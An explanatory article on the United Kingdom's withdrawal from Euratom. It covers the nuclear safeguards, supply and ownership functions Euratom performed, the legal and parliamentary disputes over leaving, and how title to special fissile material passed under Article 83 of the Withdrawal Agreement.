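# The United Kingdom's withdrawal from Euratom and the safeguards regime that replaced it

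## What Euratom did for Britain before 2021

The European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, is an organisation of European states that promotes and polices civil nuclear energy. Six countries signed its founding treaty in March 1957, and the United Kingdom joined on 1 January 1973. According to the UK government's *Euratom Exit Factsheet Euratom* (2017), Euratom is legally distinct from the European Union but has the same members and uses the same institutions, including the European Commission. Britain left both bodies on 31 January 2020, but Euratom's rules continued to apply there during a transition period that ended at 23:00 on 31 December 2020.

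For 48 years, Euratom membership provided Britain with several things that a nuclear country otherwise has to arrange separately. Euratom inspected British nuclear sites and kept the central accounts of the material in them. It held rights over the contracts for buying and selling that material, and legally owned the most sensitive part of it. It also signed the treaties under which Britain traded with other nuclear countries, and paid for research. All these arrangements depended on a single treaty, so Britain lost them all at once when the treaty stopped applying.

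### What safeguards are

"Safeguards" are the measures by which a country shows that nobody has diverted its civil nuclear material to weapons. The UK government's *Euratom exit factsheet key terms* lists accountancy and reporting, inspection, containment, and surveillance, which includes cameras in some facilities. Safeguards differ from nuclear safety, which is the prevention of accidents, and nuclear security, which is the physical protection of sites and material. A plant can be safe and secure but still fail on safeguards if its records do not match the material it holds. Britain had a national regulator for safety and security, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), but relied on Euratom for safeguards.

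Most of the work is bookkeeping. Operators account for their material by "material balance area", an area in which they can measure both the stock and whatever enters or leaves. For example, a store that starts the year with 1,000 kilograms of uranium, receives 50 and ships 30 should then hold 1,020 kilograms. If staff measure only 1,019.8, the difference may be due to measurement error, a recording mistake or theft, and somebody independent has to judge which is most likely.

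The UK government's *Nuclear Safeguards Bill Fact Sheet Euratom Safeguards Inspections* (2018) describes how Euratom checked nuclear material. Operators declared the "basic technical characteristics" of each installation, which covered what it did and how it kept track of its material. They filed their accounts electronically, and a database checked each file for lateness, formatting errors and contradictions. Software then compared every declared shipment between two areas in the EU with the declared receipt. Inspectors checked the declarations against the operator's own records and visited the stores to measure the stock, take samples, and check cameras and tamper-proof seals. Large plants had fixed instruments, while holders of small amounts had a simpler check.

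The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies worldwide that civil nuclear material does not go into weapons, expects each country to run a central accounting system of this kind. Euratom's system served this purpose for Britain. The ONR supported it by passing operators' reports to Euratom, and received notice of inspections and copies of the letters that followed them.

### Why a nuclear-weapon state accepted inspection

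The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 did not oblige Britain to accept international safeguards. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) and requires only its other parties to open their nuclear material to the IAEA. All five have nevertheless signed "voluntary offer agreements", which let the IAEA inspect civil facilities but allow the state to exclude facilities or material for national security reasons.

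The original motive was largely commercial. Countries without nuclear weapons worried that safeguards would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage against competitors in the weapon states. ONR's *IAEA safeguards* explains that the offers were meant to allay that worry. John Moore, an energy minister, said in a written answer in Hansard (1983) that Britain wanted more countries to join the treaty and was showing them that they would not lose business by it. He also said the offer was "not intended to provide an assurance to other Governments" that civil material would stay out of the defence programme. Britain could withdraw material for national security reasons, and the safeguards authorities would then be notified. Moore added that Britain had never withdrawn plutonium that came from its electricity boards' power stations.

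The official explanation had shifted by 2018, when the explanatory notes to the *Nuclear Safeguards Act 2018* (2018) presented the weapon states' voluntary acceptance of monitoring as a way to reassure international partners that civil material stays in civil use. This is hard to reconcile with Moore's answer, which fits the agreement better, since a state that may withdraw material on national security grounds has not promised much about the future. Britain made a firmer promise in its supply agreements. Countries that sold it nuclear material could require that the material be used for civil purposes, and Moore told the Commons that Britain could not withdraw material under such a condition.

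The Euratom treaty is eleven years older than the Non-Proliferation Treaty and does not distinguish between members with nuclear weapons and members without them, as Natalia Sudakovova pointed out in *BREXATOM* (2019), a study for the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium. Article 84 of the current text, the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016), forbids discrimination based on the material's intended use. It exempts material for defence only while a state is specially processing it for that purpose, or once the state has placed it in a military establishment. A civil enrichment plant in England therefore came under the same rules as one in Germany, and neither government had a choice.

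Euratom's safeguards also differed slightly in purpose from the IAEA's. Under Article 77 the Commission had to satisfy itself that nobody diverted material from its "intended uses as declared by the users". The test is whether those declarations are true, so a false one fails even if no weapon is involved.

### The functions and their treaty articles

Articles 77 to 85 of the Euratom treaty give the European Commission safeguards powers that are strong by international standards. Its inspectors had access "at all times" to all places, data and people connected with safeguarded material, as far as their work required. British officials could accompany them but could not delay them. If a site refused entry, the Commission could apply to the President of the EU's Court of Justice, who had three days to decide whether to compel it. If delay was dangerous, the Commission could issue the order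 itself and seek approval afterwards. It could also punish a company directly, starting with a warning or the loss of financial or technical help. More severely, it could put the company under an administrator, chosen jointly with the state, for up to four months, or take the nuclear material away. In practice the work was routine, with some 220 inspections in Britain in 2014, according to the UK government's *Euratom Exit Factsheet The UK's current Nuclear Safeguards Regime* (2017).

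Under Articles 86 and 87 of the Euratom Treaty, Euratom owned the "special fissile material" in civil use, but whoever lawfully held it had an unlimited right to use and consume it. The term covers plutonium-239, uranium-233 and uranium enriched in uranium-235 or uranium-233.

Article 52 created the Euratom Supply Agency to manage the supply of nuclear material. The Agency has an option to acquire material produced in the member states and an exclusive right to conclude supply contracts, which under Article 64 extends to imports. A British power company therefore could not legally buy uranium directly from a Canadian mine, because the contract had to go through the Agency. The purpose was equal access, so that no large buyer or favoured country could monopolise the supply. Under Article 66, users may contract directly with outside suppliers for a year if the Commission finds that the Agency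 cannot deliver in reasonable time or can do so only at excessive prices. The Commission can extend that period.

Article 101 lets Euratom make treaties with countries outside it. The important ones for Britain were nuclear cooperation agreements, which set the conditions for trade in nuclear material, equipment and technology between two parties. Britain's nuclear trade with the United States, for example, was covered by a US-Euratom agreement that took effect on 12 April 1996, and the UK government (2018) had to refer back to it when drawing up a replacement. Member states could still make their own nuclear agreements, but Article 103 required them to send the draft to the Commission first. If the Commission objected, the state had to meet the objection or win a ruling from the Court.

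Nuclear trade depended on inspection. Article 77 also made the Commission responsible for checking that Euratom kept its safeguards commitments to outside suppliers. A supplier such as the United States could sell to a British plant because Euratom's inspectors would track the material after it arrived. A new trade treaty would have been of little use to Britain without an inspectorate that suppliers trusted, which is a large part of why Britain could not replace Euratom's functions gradually, one at a time.

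Articles 4 to 7 cover research. The Council of member governments unanimously adopts research programmes of up to five years, which are funded from Euratom's budget. During the exit negotiations, Euratom ran the nuclear part of Horizon 2020, the EU's collaborative research fund. Articles 92 to 97 create a common market in nuclear goods, free of customs duties, and remove most nationality restrictions on skilled nuclear jobs.

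The Euratom Treaty also allowed members to withdraw, because its Article 106a applies Article 50 of the Treaty on European Union, the EU's withdrawal clause, to Euratom.

### The three-sided agreement with the IAEA

Britain made its voluntary offer through a treaty with Euratom and the IAEA, which was concluded on 6 September 1976 and entered into force on 14 August 1978. The IAEA published it as *The Text of the Agreement of 6 September 1976* (INFCIRC/263). According to Sudakovova, Britain was the first nuclear-weapon state to conclude such an agreement.

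Britain gave the IAEA a list of its civil nuclear facilities, and Euratom supplied the nuclear material accounts and basic design information for everything on it. The IAEA then chose ("designated") only a few of the facilities for inspection. The UK government's *Nuclear Safeguards Bill Fact Sheet The IAEA* (2017) names as designated the parts of Sellafield, in Cumbria, that hold separated plutonium, and the gas centrifuge enrichment plant at Capenhurst, in Cheshire. More than 100 facilities and other holders of nuclear material came under Euratom safeguards, and the only international inspectors who ever visited most of them were Euratom's.

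The UK government had the right to withdraw material from safeguards for national security, but by 2017 its withdrawals had dwindled to small quantities for uses such as calibrating instruments and shielding against radiation. Material could also move from defence stocks into safeguards. When the government concluded that it no longer needed substantial quantities of its defence stocks, it cited the Euratom treaty and INFCIRC/263 among the obligations that would govern the surplus.

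An Additional Protocol, also between Britain, Euratom and the IAEA, followed in 1998 and took effect in 2004. The IAEA had devised such protocols after Iraq built a secret weapons programme despite ordinary inspections, and they give the agency more information and wider access. In a weapon state, their use is partly indirect. British organisations must report certain nuclear research they do with partners in non-weapon states, which helps the IAEA notice undeclared work abroad.

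Euratom and the IAEA both inspected the designated sites and had to avoid duplicating each other's work. Euratom's non-weapon members had their own agreement with the IAEA, in force since 1977. The working rules negotiated for Britain were entirely different, but the European Commission (1979) expected them to produce the same practical results. In April 1992 the two inspectorates signed a "New Partnership Approach" for the whole Community. They adopted common methods and instruments, pooled laboratory analysis to reduce the number of samples, and stopped duplicating tasks under a principle of "one-job-one-person". Each still drew its own conclusions. Piotr Szymanski, a former head of nuclear safeguards at the Commission, quoted by Sudakovova, credited the approach with significant cuts in inspection effort on both sides. He was describing his own department's work, though inspection effort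 can be measured.

Britain's reliance on Euratom made its exit harder. The IAEA received its figures on Britain through Euratom, which also owned some of the safeguards equipment on British sites. Euratom was a party to the safeguards agreement too, so Britain and the IAEA could not simply continue it between themselves. According to the IAEA's record, that agreement terminated at 23:00 GMT on 31 December 2020, when a new agreement between Britain and the IAEA entered into force.

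### Britain's civil nuclear material

Euratom inspected one of the most varied civil nuclear industries in Europe. It included power reactors, the Capenhurst plant, which enriches uranium, and factories that make uranium fuel. At Sellafield, operators had for decades dissolved spent fuel to extract its plutonium, most of which is still there. Universities, research centres and small businesses held small amounts of nuclear material.

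The table compares holdings on the day Euratom's rules ended with the latest published holdings. Both sets of figures come from ONR, the latest from its *2024 annual figures for holdings of civil unirradiated plutonium United Kingdom*.

| Civil material in Britain | 31 December 2020 | 31 December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 140.2 tonnes | 140.9 tonnes |
| of which foreign-owned | 24.1 tonnes | 24.1 tonnes |
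| Plutonium still inside spent fuel | 26 tonnes | 31 tonnes |
| Highly enriched uranium | 737 kg | 637 kg |
| Depleted, natural and low-enriched uranium | about 120,000 tonnes | 135,400 tonnes |

Separated plutonium matters most because a state could use it in weapons without first extracting it from radioactive fuel. The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts, estimates in *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) that the world had about 570 tonnes at the start of 2025. Britain holds roughly a quarter of that. The British-owned civil stock, 116.8 tonnes, is more than thirty times the 3.2 tonnes that IPFM estimates Britain has in weapons or available for them. Japan owns 21.7 tonnes, most of the foreign plutonium in Britain, and Italy owns 1.58 tonnes, according to IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026).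 Other governments therefore had a direct interest in who would monitor Sellafield. According to IPFM's *United Kingdom plans to immobilize civilian plutonium* (2025), the British government leaned towards turning its own plutonium there into reactor fuel in 2011, but decided in January 2025 to immobilise it.

Until the end of 2020, Euratom safeguards covered Britain's whole civil plutonium stock, as they still cover France's. IPFM counts all 99.25 tonnes of France's own civil plutonium as under international safeguards, because Euratom inspects it, but none of Britain's 116.8 tonnes. The IAEA does still cover some separated plutonium at Sellafield. ONR's *Safeguards Annual Report 2025* describes a plan to keep "the current quantity" under IAEA safeguards as the cans move to a newer store. ONR gives neither a tonnage nor an owner for that quantity, so it is uncertain how much of the British-owned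 stock international inspectors now see.

### From the referendum to the end of Euratom's rules

The transition period ended four and a half years after the referendum, and Britain gave notice of its withdrawal nine months after the vote.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 June 2016 | British voters choose to leave the EU. The ballot paper does not mention Euratom. |
| 26 January 2017 | The government announces that Britain will leave Euratom as well. |
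| 29 March 2017 | Prime Minister Theresa May gives notice of withdrawal from both bodies. |
| 7 June 2018 | Britain and the IAEA sign two-party replacements for the 1976 agreement and its Additional Protocol. |
| 26 June 2018 | The Nuclear Safeguards Act 2018 becomes law. |
| 14 November 2018 | Negotiators settle a draft Withdrawal Agreement. Articles 79 to 85 deal with nuclear matters. |
| 31 January 2020 | Britain leaves the EU and Euratom, and the transition period begins. |
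| 31 December 2020, 23:00 | Euratom's rules stop applying in Britain. The 1976 agreement ends and its replacement takes effect. |
| 1 January 2021 | The ONR begins its first full day as Britain's safeguards regulator. |

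## The decision to leave Euratom

The Euratom treaty had no exit clause until December 2009, when the Treaty of Lisbon took effect and added Article 106a. That article applies many EU treaty provisions to Euratom, including Article 50, the withdrawal clause. For this purpose, "the Union" in Article 50 means Euratom. A departing government notifies the European Council, made up of the members' heads of government, and then negotiates terms. Its membership ends when a withdrawal agreement takes effect or, failing that, two years after the notice, unless the departing state and all the others agree to extend the deadline.

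The Supreme Court ruled in January 2017 that British ministers needed Parliament's authority to give notice of withdrawal. The bill they introduced on 26 January authorised notice under Article 50 of the Treaty on European Union and did not name Euratom. The government disclosed only in the explanatory notes that it also meant to leave Euratom. It held that the bill covered Euratom because a 2008 Act had defined "EU" in British statutes to include it. Theresa May gave notice on 29 March. *The dangers of fission* (2017), a commentary by the London barristers' chambers Monckton Chambers, says that her letter gave notice for the EU in one sentence and for Euratom in the next, citing Article 106a of the Euratom Treaty.

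The referendum ballot paper named only the European Union, and Euratom had hardly come up in the campaign. Silke Goldberg, a nuclear lawyer at Herbert Smith Freehills, thought it unclear whether "European Union" included Euratom, according to Sudakovova's summary of her objections.

### The government's argument

The official case for leaving Euratom was that a country leaving the EU had to leave Euratom as well. The two were "uniquely legally joined" because Euratom uses the EU's Commission, Council and Court of Justice, and no country outside the EU had ever been a full member of Euratom.

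In a statement reproduced by Lowry (2017), the government conceded that the Euratom and EU treaties were separate but called them "legally entwined", with a common budget. No state has ever belonged to Euratom without also belonging to the EU, but that does not show that the Euratom treaty forbids it. The government needed a further reason to conclude that the treaty did.

Within days of the bill's publication, Steve Peers, a professor of EU law, offered a better argument. Peers (2017), in *The UK Brexits Euratom*, explained that Article 106a of the Euratom Treaty might let a state use Article 50 to leave either body separately, or might require a state leaving the EU to leave both. He favoured the second reading because Article 106a also imports ten other articles of the Treaty on European Union and 85 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, most of them about the institutions.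 If Britain had left only the EU, it would have kept its members of the European Parliament, its commissioner, its place on the Council and its judges. Peers found it hard to believe that the drafters had intended this. The member states could have amended the treaty to avoid it, but he doubted that the remaining ones would do so for Britain's benefit.

This argument from absurdity shows that the treaty would have worked very badly with Britain half inside, but not that the treaty prohibited it. *The UK's relationship with Euratom*, an October 2017 briefing from Goldberg's firm, Herbert Smith Freehills, took the opposite view and said that the law had not required Britain to leave. But the briefing's list of what staying would involve began with changes to the Euratom treaty, so Goldberg and Peers differed less in practice than it seemed. They mostly disagreed about whether the other governments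 could be persuaded.

Other lawyers concentrated on the notice itself. Leech and Cowen, in *Viewpoint*, pointed out that the 2008 Act defines words in British legislation and cannot change the meaning of Article 50, which is part of an international treaty. They thought Euratom had its own exit process, which would begin only when Britain gave a separate notice. McDermott Will & Emery, another law firm, read Article 106a in the same way. May's letter supports them, since a separate notice for Euratom would have been pointless if the EU notice had covered both. (Herbert Smith Freehills complained that the notice did not mention Article 106a, but it did.)

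However, this point supported the critics' case less than they sometimes supposed. If leaving Euratom required a separate notice, Britain could have chosen when to start the two-year countdown, and Leech and Cowen wanted it to do the preparatory work first. But that does not mean Britain could have stayed in Euratom permanently after leaving the EU, a possibility Peers had rejected.

Ministers kept their legal advice private, and no court ever ruled on whether leaving the EU required leaving Euratom. Energy Voice reported that Ed Vaizey, a Conservative former minister, asked them to publish a "distilled" version of the advice, and Utility Week reported a warning from his colleague Bob Neill that somebody would probably sue if they refused. Monckton Chambers suggested that the risk of litigation was itself a reason to keep quiet. If ministers had said plainly that the law gave them no choice,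 a claimant could have asked a British court to quash the decision as a legal error. The British judges would probably have referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice, which the government wanted to avoid.

### The Court of Justice as a motive

In February 2017 the energy minister, Jesse Norman, told a Lords committee that giving notice to leave Euratom was a "regrettable necessity". Norman did not say whether the necessity was legal or political. Goldberg thought it was political because the government did not want to accept the jurisdiction of an institution outside Britain. James Chapman, a former chief of staff to the Brexit secretary, David Davis, blamed May's "absolutist" position, according to Utility Week's *Parliament may rebel on Euratom*. As Smith noted in *The Nuclear Safeguards Bill may not protect the UK's nuclear industry*, written for the Institute for Government,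 a London think tank, Euratom membership crossed two of May's negotiating red lines. It brought the Court's jurisdiction and required free movement for nuclear specialists.

Monckton Chambers, however, quotes an unnamed Whitehall official from the *Guardian*, who said that both the British government and the European Commission had believed the exit to be legally necessary. This is compatible with Chapman's account. Ministers may well have believed their lawyers, and the red line on the Court helps to explain why they showed so little interest in finding a way round the legal difficulty. Peers had observed at the outset that, even if the legal reading was wrong, the government would want to leave both bodies together to get out of the EU's institutions.

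Withdrawal was a large step to take over the European Court of Justice's role, which was a minor part of Euratom's work. The Court had played little part in the daily running of British nuclear sites. In 2005 it ruled, in Britain's favour, that the treaty did not cover the decommissioning of a naval training reactor at Greenwich, though Lord Warner, an independent peer, wrongly told the Lords that it had never intervened in a Euratom matter. Some prominent Leavers also saw no need to leave Euratom. InFacts' *Leaving Euratom could wreak nuclear havoc* quotes Dominic Cummings, who had directed the official Leave campaign, calling the government "morons" for withdrawing.

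### The alternatives

Full membership from outside the EU would have needed new rules on how Britain chose its representatives in the institutions and paid into Euratom's budget. Herbert Smith Freehills said these obstacles were not insurmountable and thought the politics harder. Britain would have had to amend its withdrawal notice, and so admit that it could also reverse its decision to leave the EU. Armstrong pointed out in *Brexit, Euratom and Article 50* that nobody knew in 2017 whether a state could do that. The Court of Justice ruled in December 2018 that a state could revoke its notice unilaterally, but by then Britain had negotiated its departure from both bodies. According to Utility Week's *MPs warn against European nuclear framework exit*, the Commons' Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS) Committee was alarmed by the exit but concluded in May 2017 that permanent membership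 was "politically unfeasible" because of the decision on the Court.

Association seemed an easier option, and Article 206 of the Euratom treaty allows association agreements with outside countries. Switzerland has one, but it is about research. Angela Hepworth of EDF, which runs Britain's nuclear power stations, told the inquiry for *Brexit*, a House of Lords committee's report on energy security, that such a deal would be good for research but would do nothing for the movement of fuel, components, information and staff. Norway's arrangements, a set of technical agreements and some shared programmes, were no closer to what Britain needed.

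A broader association would have had to be created. It would also have needed the consent of the European Parliament and the unanimous approval of the Council, where Austria, which opposes nuclear power, would have had a veto. The responsible minister, Richard Harrington, told the Lords committee that he could not say Britain would seek associate membership, "because there is no definition of that". According to TheyWorkForYou's *Nuclear safeguards*, Labour proposed in November 2017 that ministers certify, before using their new safeguards powers, that neither membership nor a suitable association was possible. In January 2018 MPs debated an amendment requiring a strategy for associate membership, or an explanation of why Britain could not have it. Neither proposal became law.

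Britain could also have left Euratom but kept its inspectors. Stephen Kerr, a Conservative MP, told the Commons that this was the government's stated preference. The BEIS Committee recommended much the same in *UK should stay within Euratom regime and ECJ jurisdiction* (December 2017). As the title suggests, this would have meant accepting the Court's jurisdiction. Monckton Chambers had already warned that any arrangement under Euratom would mean accepting the authority of both the Commission and the Court. Britain eventually took the remaining option and became an ordinary non-member with a nuclear cooperation agreement, which needed only a qualified majority of the Council.

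Critics who accepted the exit asked for more time. The BEIS Committee wanted a temporary extension of membership, if that was legal. The Lords committee suggested that Euratom might have its own transition, since May had given two separate notices. Labour proposed a transition on full membership terms, including payments, but lost in the bill committee, according to Utility Week's *Government defeats Labour's amendment for Euratom transition period*. The general Brexit negotiations then produced a transition that included Euratom. Britain and the EU agreed on 19 March 2018 that it would run to the end of 2020 and cover Euratom's rules, inspections and treaties with other countries. This gave the critics most of what they had asked for, but with a fixed end date.

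### The fear that trade would stop

While most industries expected Brexit to bring tariffs and delays, nuclear companies faced the danger that imports would become illegal. Without a cooperation agreement, American suppliers may not export nuclear material to a country or share nuclear information with it. Australia and Canada also require an agreement as a matter of policy. Britain had made around 50 nuclear agreements since 1956, but these offered little protection because more than 30 relied expressly on Euratom's safeguards, by Leech and Cowen's count.

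Britain's reactors supplied about a fifth of its electricity and would eventually shut down if they could not get fuel or spare parts. Georgina Wright of Chatham House, a foreign policy institute, told the Lords committee that leaving Euratom without replacement arrangements would bring the industry to a halt. Time was the main worry. World Nuclear News' *Brexit deadline too tight for nuclear, inquiry hears* reported that four expert witnesses told MPs in February 2017 that even transitional measures would be hard to complete in two years. Each supplier would want to see a working safeguards system, and the ONR had said it was unlikely to match Euratom's standards by March 2019. Foreign legislatures would then have to approve the agreements. Lord Hutton, a former Labour minister who chaired the Nuclear Industry Association, asked what Britain would do if a budget dispute shut down the American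 government at the wrong moment.

The government replied that the only essential agreements were those with the IAEA and with the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan, the four countries that required a treaty before they would trade. Ministers said that talks with all four countries were on track. The texts would closely follow Euratom's. Harrington expected approval by Congress to be a formality, though the government's spokesman in the Lords, Lord Henley, admitted that he knew of no American assurance about timing.

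Britain signed its agreement with the United States on 4 May 2018, a month before it signed its new agreements with the IAEA. This supported the government on one point against the Lords committee, which had written that Britain could not begin negotiating trade agreements until it had satisfied the IAEA about its safeguards.

A few peers and MPs thought leaving Euratom was worthwhile in itself. Viscount Trenchard, a Conservative, called Euratom's inspections cumbersome and expensive and wanted a British system built to the IAEA's requirements instead. The BEIS Committee looked for such benefits in its inquiry *Brexit and the implications for UK business* but found "no obvious advantages from regulatory divergence" and said that neither the industry nor the government was seeking any.

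Ministers could reasonably argue that the agreements would probably be ready. Their dispute with Parliament was mostly about what would happen if one was late, and they had much less to say about that.

### Parliament and the attempt to delay

In February 2017, before May gave notice, opposition MPs proposed New Clause 192, under which the government would have treated the exit from Euratom as separate from the exit from the EU. It lost by 49 votes, according to the pro-EU science campaigner Mike Galsworthy. The next opportunity was the Nuclear Safeguards Bill, which the government introduced in October 2017 to give the ONR its new powers.

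On 20 March 2018, the day after the transition deal, the House of Lords debated a possible delay to leaving Euratom (Hansard, *Nuclear Safeguards Bill*, 2018). Lord Broers, an independent peer and engineer, moved Amendment 3. It would require ministers to ask the EU to suspend Britain's withdrawal from Euratom, but not from the EU, if certain agreements were not in place on 1 March 2019, four weeks before the planned exit.

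Henley called the exit "a done deal", since Parliament had authorised the notice and the EU had accepted it. The Earl of Selborne, a Conservative, answered that one Act can amend another. Henley also objected that the amendment clashed with the new transition, that it would force ministers to make "a request that we know is futile", and that a negotiating position did not belong in a statute. His stronger objection was that the list of agreements was drafted so broadly that it could have covered Uzbekistan, Kazakhstan, Argentina and Ukraine, none of which required a treaty for nuclear trade. Broers replied that the Commons could correct the wording, and that he had heard "too many assurances that have not been fulfilled". The Lords passed the amendment by 265 votes to 194. They defeated the government again that day, by 244 to 194, so that its progress reports to Parliament could cover nuclear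 research and trade.

On 8 May the Commons rejected Amendment 3 by 306 votes to 278. Kwasi Kwarteng, a Conservative MP, suspected "a ruse to prolong our membership of Euratom", because its proposers did not expect Britain to finish the agreements in time. Layla Moran, a Liberal Democrat, pointed out that the delay in leaving would end as soon as Britain finished them. The government had proposed a substitute, which became section 4 of the *Nuclear Safeguards Act 2018*. The substitute put a negotiating request by ministers into the statute, although the government had argued in March that such requests did not belong there.

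| | Lords' Amendment 3 | Section 4 of the Act |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA agreements | Voluntary offer agreement, and recognition of the ONR as safeguards authority | Voluntary offer agreement and Additional Protocol |
| Trade agreements | Countries with which Britain had used Euratom's treaties in the past three years | Australia, Canada, Japan and the United States |
| Condition that avoids a request | All agreements in place on 1 March 2019 | All signed 28 days before exit day, or Euratom's arrangements due to continue for any that were not |
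| What ministers must otherwise request | Suspension of withdrawal from Euratom | Continuation of the Euratom arrangement matching each missing agreement |

Labour's energy spokesman, Alan Whitehead, welcomed what he regarded as a U-turn but pointed out that ministers could avoid making the request if, in the Secretary of State's opinion, a continuation of Euratom's arrangements "will" be settled before exit day. Whitehead said this meant trusting that it would be "all right on the night", according to Hansard. The Lords nevertheless accepted the substitute on 6 June without a vote. Broers thought it more precise than his own text, and Hansard records warm speeches on all sides. Under both versions, Parliament could only make ministers ask, and the EU remained free to refuse.

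The wording had another weakness, which mattered more in the end. Section 4 applied to "exit day", the day Britain left the EU. Britain left on 31 January 2020, but the transition kept Euratom's arrangements going for another eleven months, until the end of 2020. Harrington had already told MPs that a transition would satisfy the test. Hutton had asked in the March debate what Britain would do if it reached the end of the transition without its trade agreements, and the Act did not require ministers to ask for anything at that point.

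## How ownership of the nuclear material passed from Euratom

Euratom legally owned most of the plutonium and enriched uranium in Britain's civil nuclear industry until 23:00 on 31 December 2020. The material stayed in the same stores, mostly at Sellafield, when ownership changed.

Negotiators had little trouble agreeing on ownership. The Institute for Government compared the papers the two sides published in the summer of 2017 and found Britain's position on ownership "never significantly diverging" from the EU's. In the end, Euratom gave up its title to all the material but kept an owner's powers over some of it.

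### Why Euratom owned nuclear material

Euratom's ownership of fissile material was a compromise between France and West Germany. In the treaty negotiations of 1955 to 1957, the French delegation wanted Euratom to own the material and have a monopoly on supplying it. It argued that this would give every member equal access and allow effective control over the material's use, without which the Americans would refuse to cooperate or would impose controls of their own. According to *Euratom's monopoly over the supply of fissile materials*, a short history from CVCE, a research centre on European integration, France mainly wanted to prevent Germany from developing an independent atomic industry and to get enough cheap material for French plants.

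West Germany wanted to promote its own industry and objected to Euratom's ownership of nuclear material and its supply monopoly, particularly when France asked in December 1956 for ten years of preferential supply. France replied that ownership and the monopoly were not negotiable, though it offered some exceptions to the monopoly. Heads of government and foreign ministers ended the dispute in Paris in February 1957 by limiting Euratom's ownership to "special" fissile materials. Under Article 91 of the treaty, national law governs the ownership of everything else. A British company could therefore own natural uranium outright, but Euratom owned any plutonium that the company's reactor made from it.

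### What the title allowed Euratom to do

Under Articles 86 and 87 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community*, Euratom owns the nuclear material. The holder has the right to use it if the holder follows the rules on safeguards and on health and safety, and respects the Supply Agency's option to acquire the material.

The holder also takes the financial risk. Suppose a plant produces plutonium worth €10 million. Under Article 89, the Agency credits the producer with €10 million, because Euratom has acquired the plutonium. If the plutonium stays with the producer, the Agency also debits the producer €10 million, and the two entries cancel out. Any later gain or loss in value falls to the holder, so Euratom could own plutonium for decades without making or losing money on it.

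Several powers accompanied the title:

- **Option.** The Supply Agency could take over the right to use newly produced material, in order to supply other users in the Community, store it or export it. If the Agency declined, the producer could use the material for its own needs, store it with the Agency's permission, or pass it to certain connected companies.
- **Export.** Special fissile material could leave the Community only through the Agency, and the Commission had to authorise the export.
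- **Deposit.** The Commission could require holders to put surplus material that they were not using, and were not ready to use, into a store under its supervision. It had to give the material back as soon as the holder asked.
- **Confiscation.** The Commission could take material away from a company that broke the safeguards rules.

Most of these powers did not depend on ownership. The Agency's option and the power of confiscation also covered natural uranium, which Euratom did not own, and the option covered ores as well. The drafters put the option and the export rule in the treaty's chapter on supply, and deposit and confiscation in the chapter on safeguards. The chapter on ownership covers little more than Euratom's title to the material, the holder's right to use it and the financial account.

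### Was the ownership only nominal?

Reed Smith's guide *The Euratom Treaty* (2017) found it unclear how far the Euratom Supply Agency had ever exercised its option on nuclear materials, or exactly which materials the option covered. The industry press was also vague about ownership. World Nuclear News' *UK government outlines implications of "no deal" Brexit* put "owned" in inverted commas when describing Euratom's position and attributed "legal title" to the operators, although Article 86 of the treaty makes Euratom the legal owner.

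Ownership also played no part in the Commission's most serious clash with Sellafield, which concerned safeguards. *Neuere Entwicklungen des Euratom-Rechts* (Grunwald 2010), a survey of Euratom law by an adviser in the Commission's legal service, recounts that the Commission found persistent breaches of the safeguards rules at the site. In 2004 it issued a directive to the British government, and when Britain did not comply, it decided to go to the Court of Justice. Six years later it had still not filed the case. In February 2006 it formally warned the site's operator, demanded remedies and threatened further action. The operator challenged the warning in court, and the court removed the case from its register in November 2009. The Commission took all these steps under its safeguards powers, which would have applied even if Britain had owned the material.

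Euratom's ownership might have decided who got the material in at least one dispute. Industrias Nucleares do Brasil (INB), which supplies fuel to Brazil's power stations, had uranium enriched by the European company Urenco and stored in Germany. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, INB agreed in 1993 to transfer some of it through a Swiss middleman, Nuexco Exchange, in return for a royalty and a similar batch later. Nuexco went bankrupt, and INB, a Texan electricity company and the Swiss bank UBS all claimed the uranium. INB lost in a German court and appealed, arguing that because the uranium had been enriched in the Community, Euratom's rules had prevented its ownership from passing to anybody else.

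The appeal court sent eleven questions to the Court of Justice. In the ninth, as listed in Poiares Maduro's opinion in *Case C-123/04* (2006), the appeal court asked whether anyone could acquire and transfer ordinary civil title to material that Euratom owned, and whether the holder's right of use was itself a form of property.

The Court did not answer them. Its five rulings, reproduced in Times Higher Education's *Uranium enrichment comes within "processing" under Euratom Treaty* (2006), dealt mainly with Article 75, which exempts certain processing contracts from the supply rules. France had argued for decades that enriching uranium for a foreign customer was processing, so the parties only had to notify the Agency. The Commission thought it was production, which would have put the uranium under the Agency's full monopoly. The Court agreed with France, which Nuclear Engineering International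 thought was probably bad for INB. Where Article 75 exempts a foreign customer's material, it also excludes Euratom's ownership, so the Court did not need to answer the ninth question.

An earlier ruling by the Court, in November 1978, touched on the ownership and movement of fissile materials. Eight months later the energy secretary, David Howell, told MPs that the ruling raised "complex" issues that the government was still considering (Hansard, 1979).

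Euratom's title to the material was nominal in daily operation. It did not affect how operators ran their stores, and it earned Euratom nothing. But it left some legal doubt about whether a private sale was complete, and that doubt becomes expensive when a buyer goes bankrupt.

### Article 83, step by step

Article 83 of the Withdrawal Agreement sets out the terms of the transfer. Under its first paragraph, Euratom stopped owning special fissile material in Britain when the transition period ended. The paragraph covers only material to which Article 86 of the Euratom treaty had applied until then, so anything Euratom had never owned was unaffected.

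The article's second paragraph gave title to whoever held the unlimited right of use at that moment. The British state as such did not acquire the material, and the article set no price. This was consistent with the old accounting rules, under which gains and losses had always fallen to the holder.

The third paragraph applies where the holder is an EU member state, or a company or person established in one. Euratom then keeps five powers over the material, even though it is in Britain and Euratom no longer owns it:

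- It may require the owner to deposit the material with the Supply Agency, or in a store that the European Commission supervises or can supervise.
- It may conclude the contracts that supply the material to anyone in Britain or another non-EU country.
- It may continue to apply part of its safeguards regulation, from the article on exports and shipments.
- The owner needs permission from its home country's authorities to export the material to a non-EU country.
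- Euratom may exercise any other right that ownership under Article 86 would have given it.

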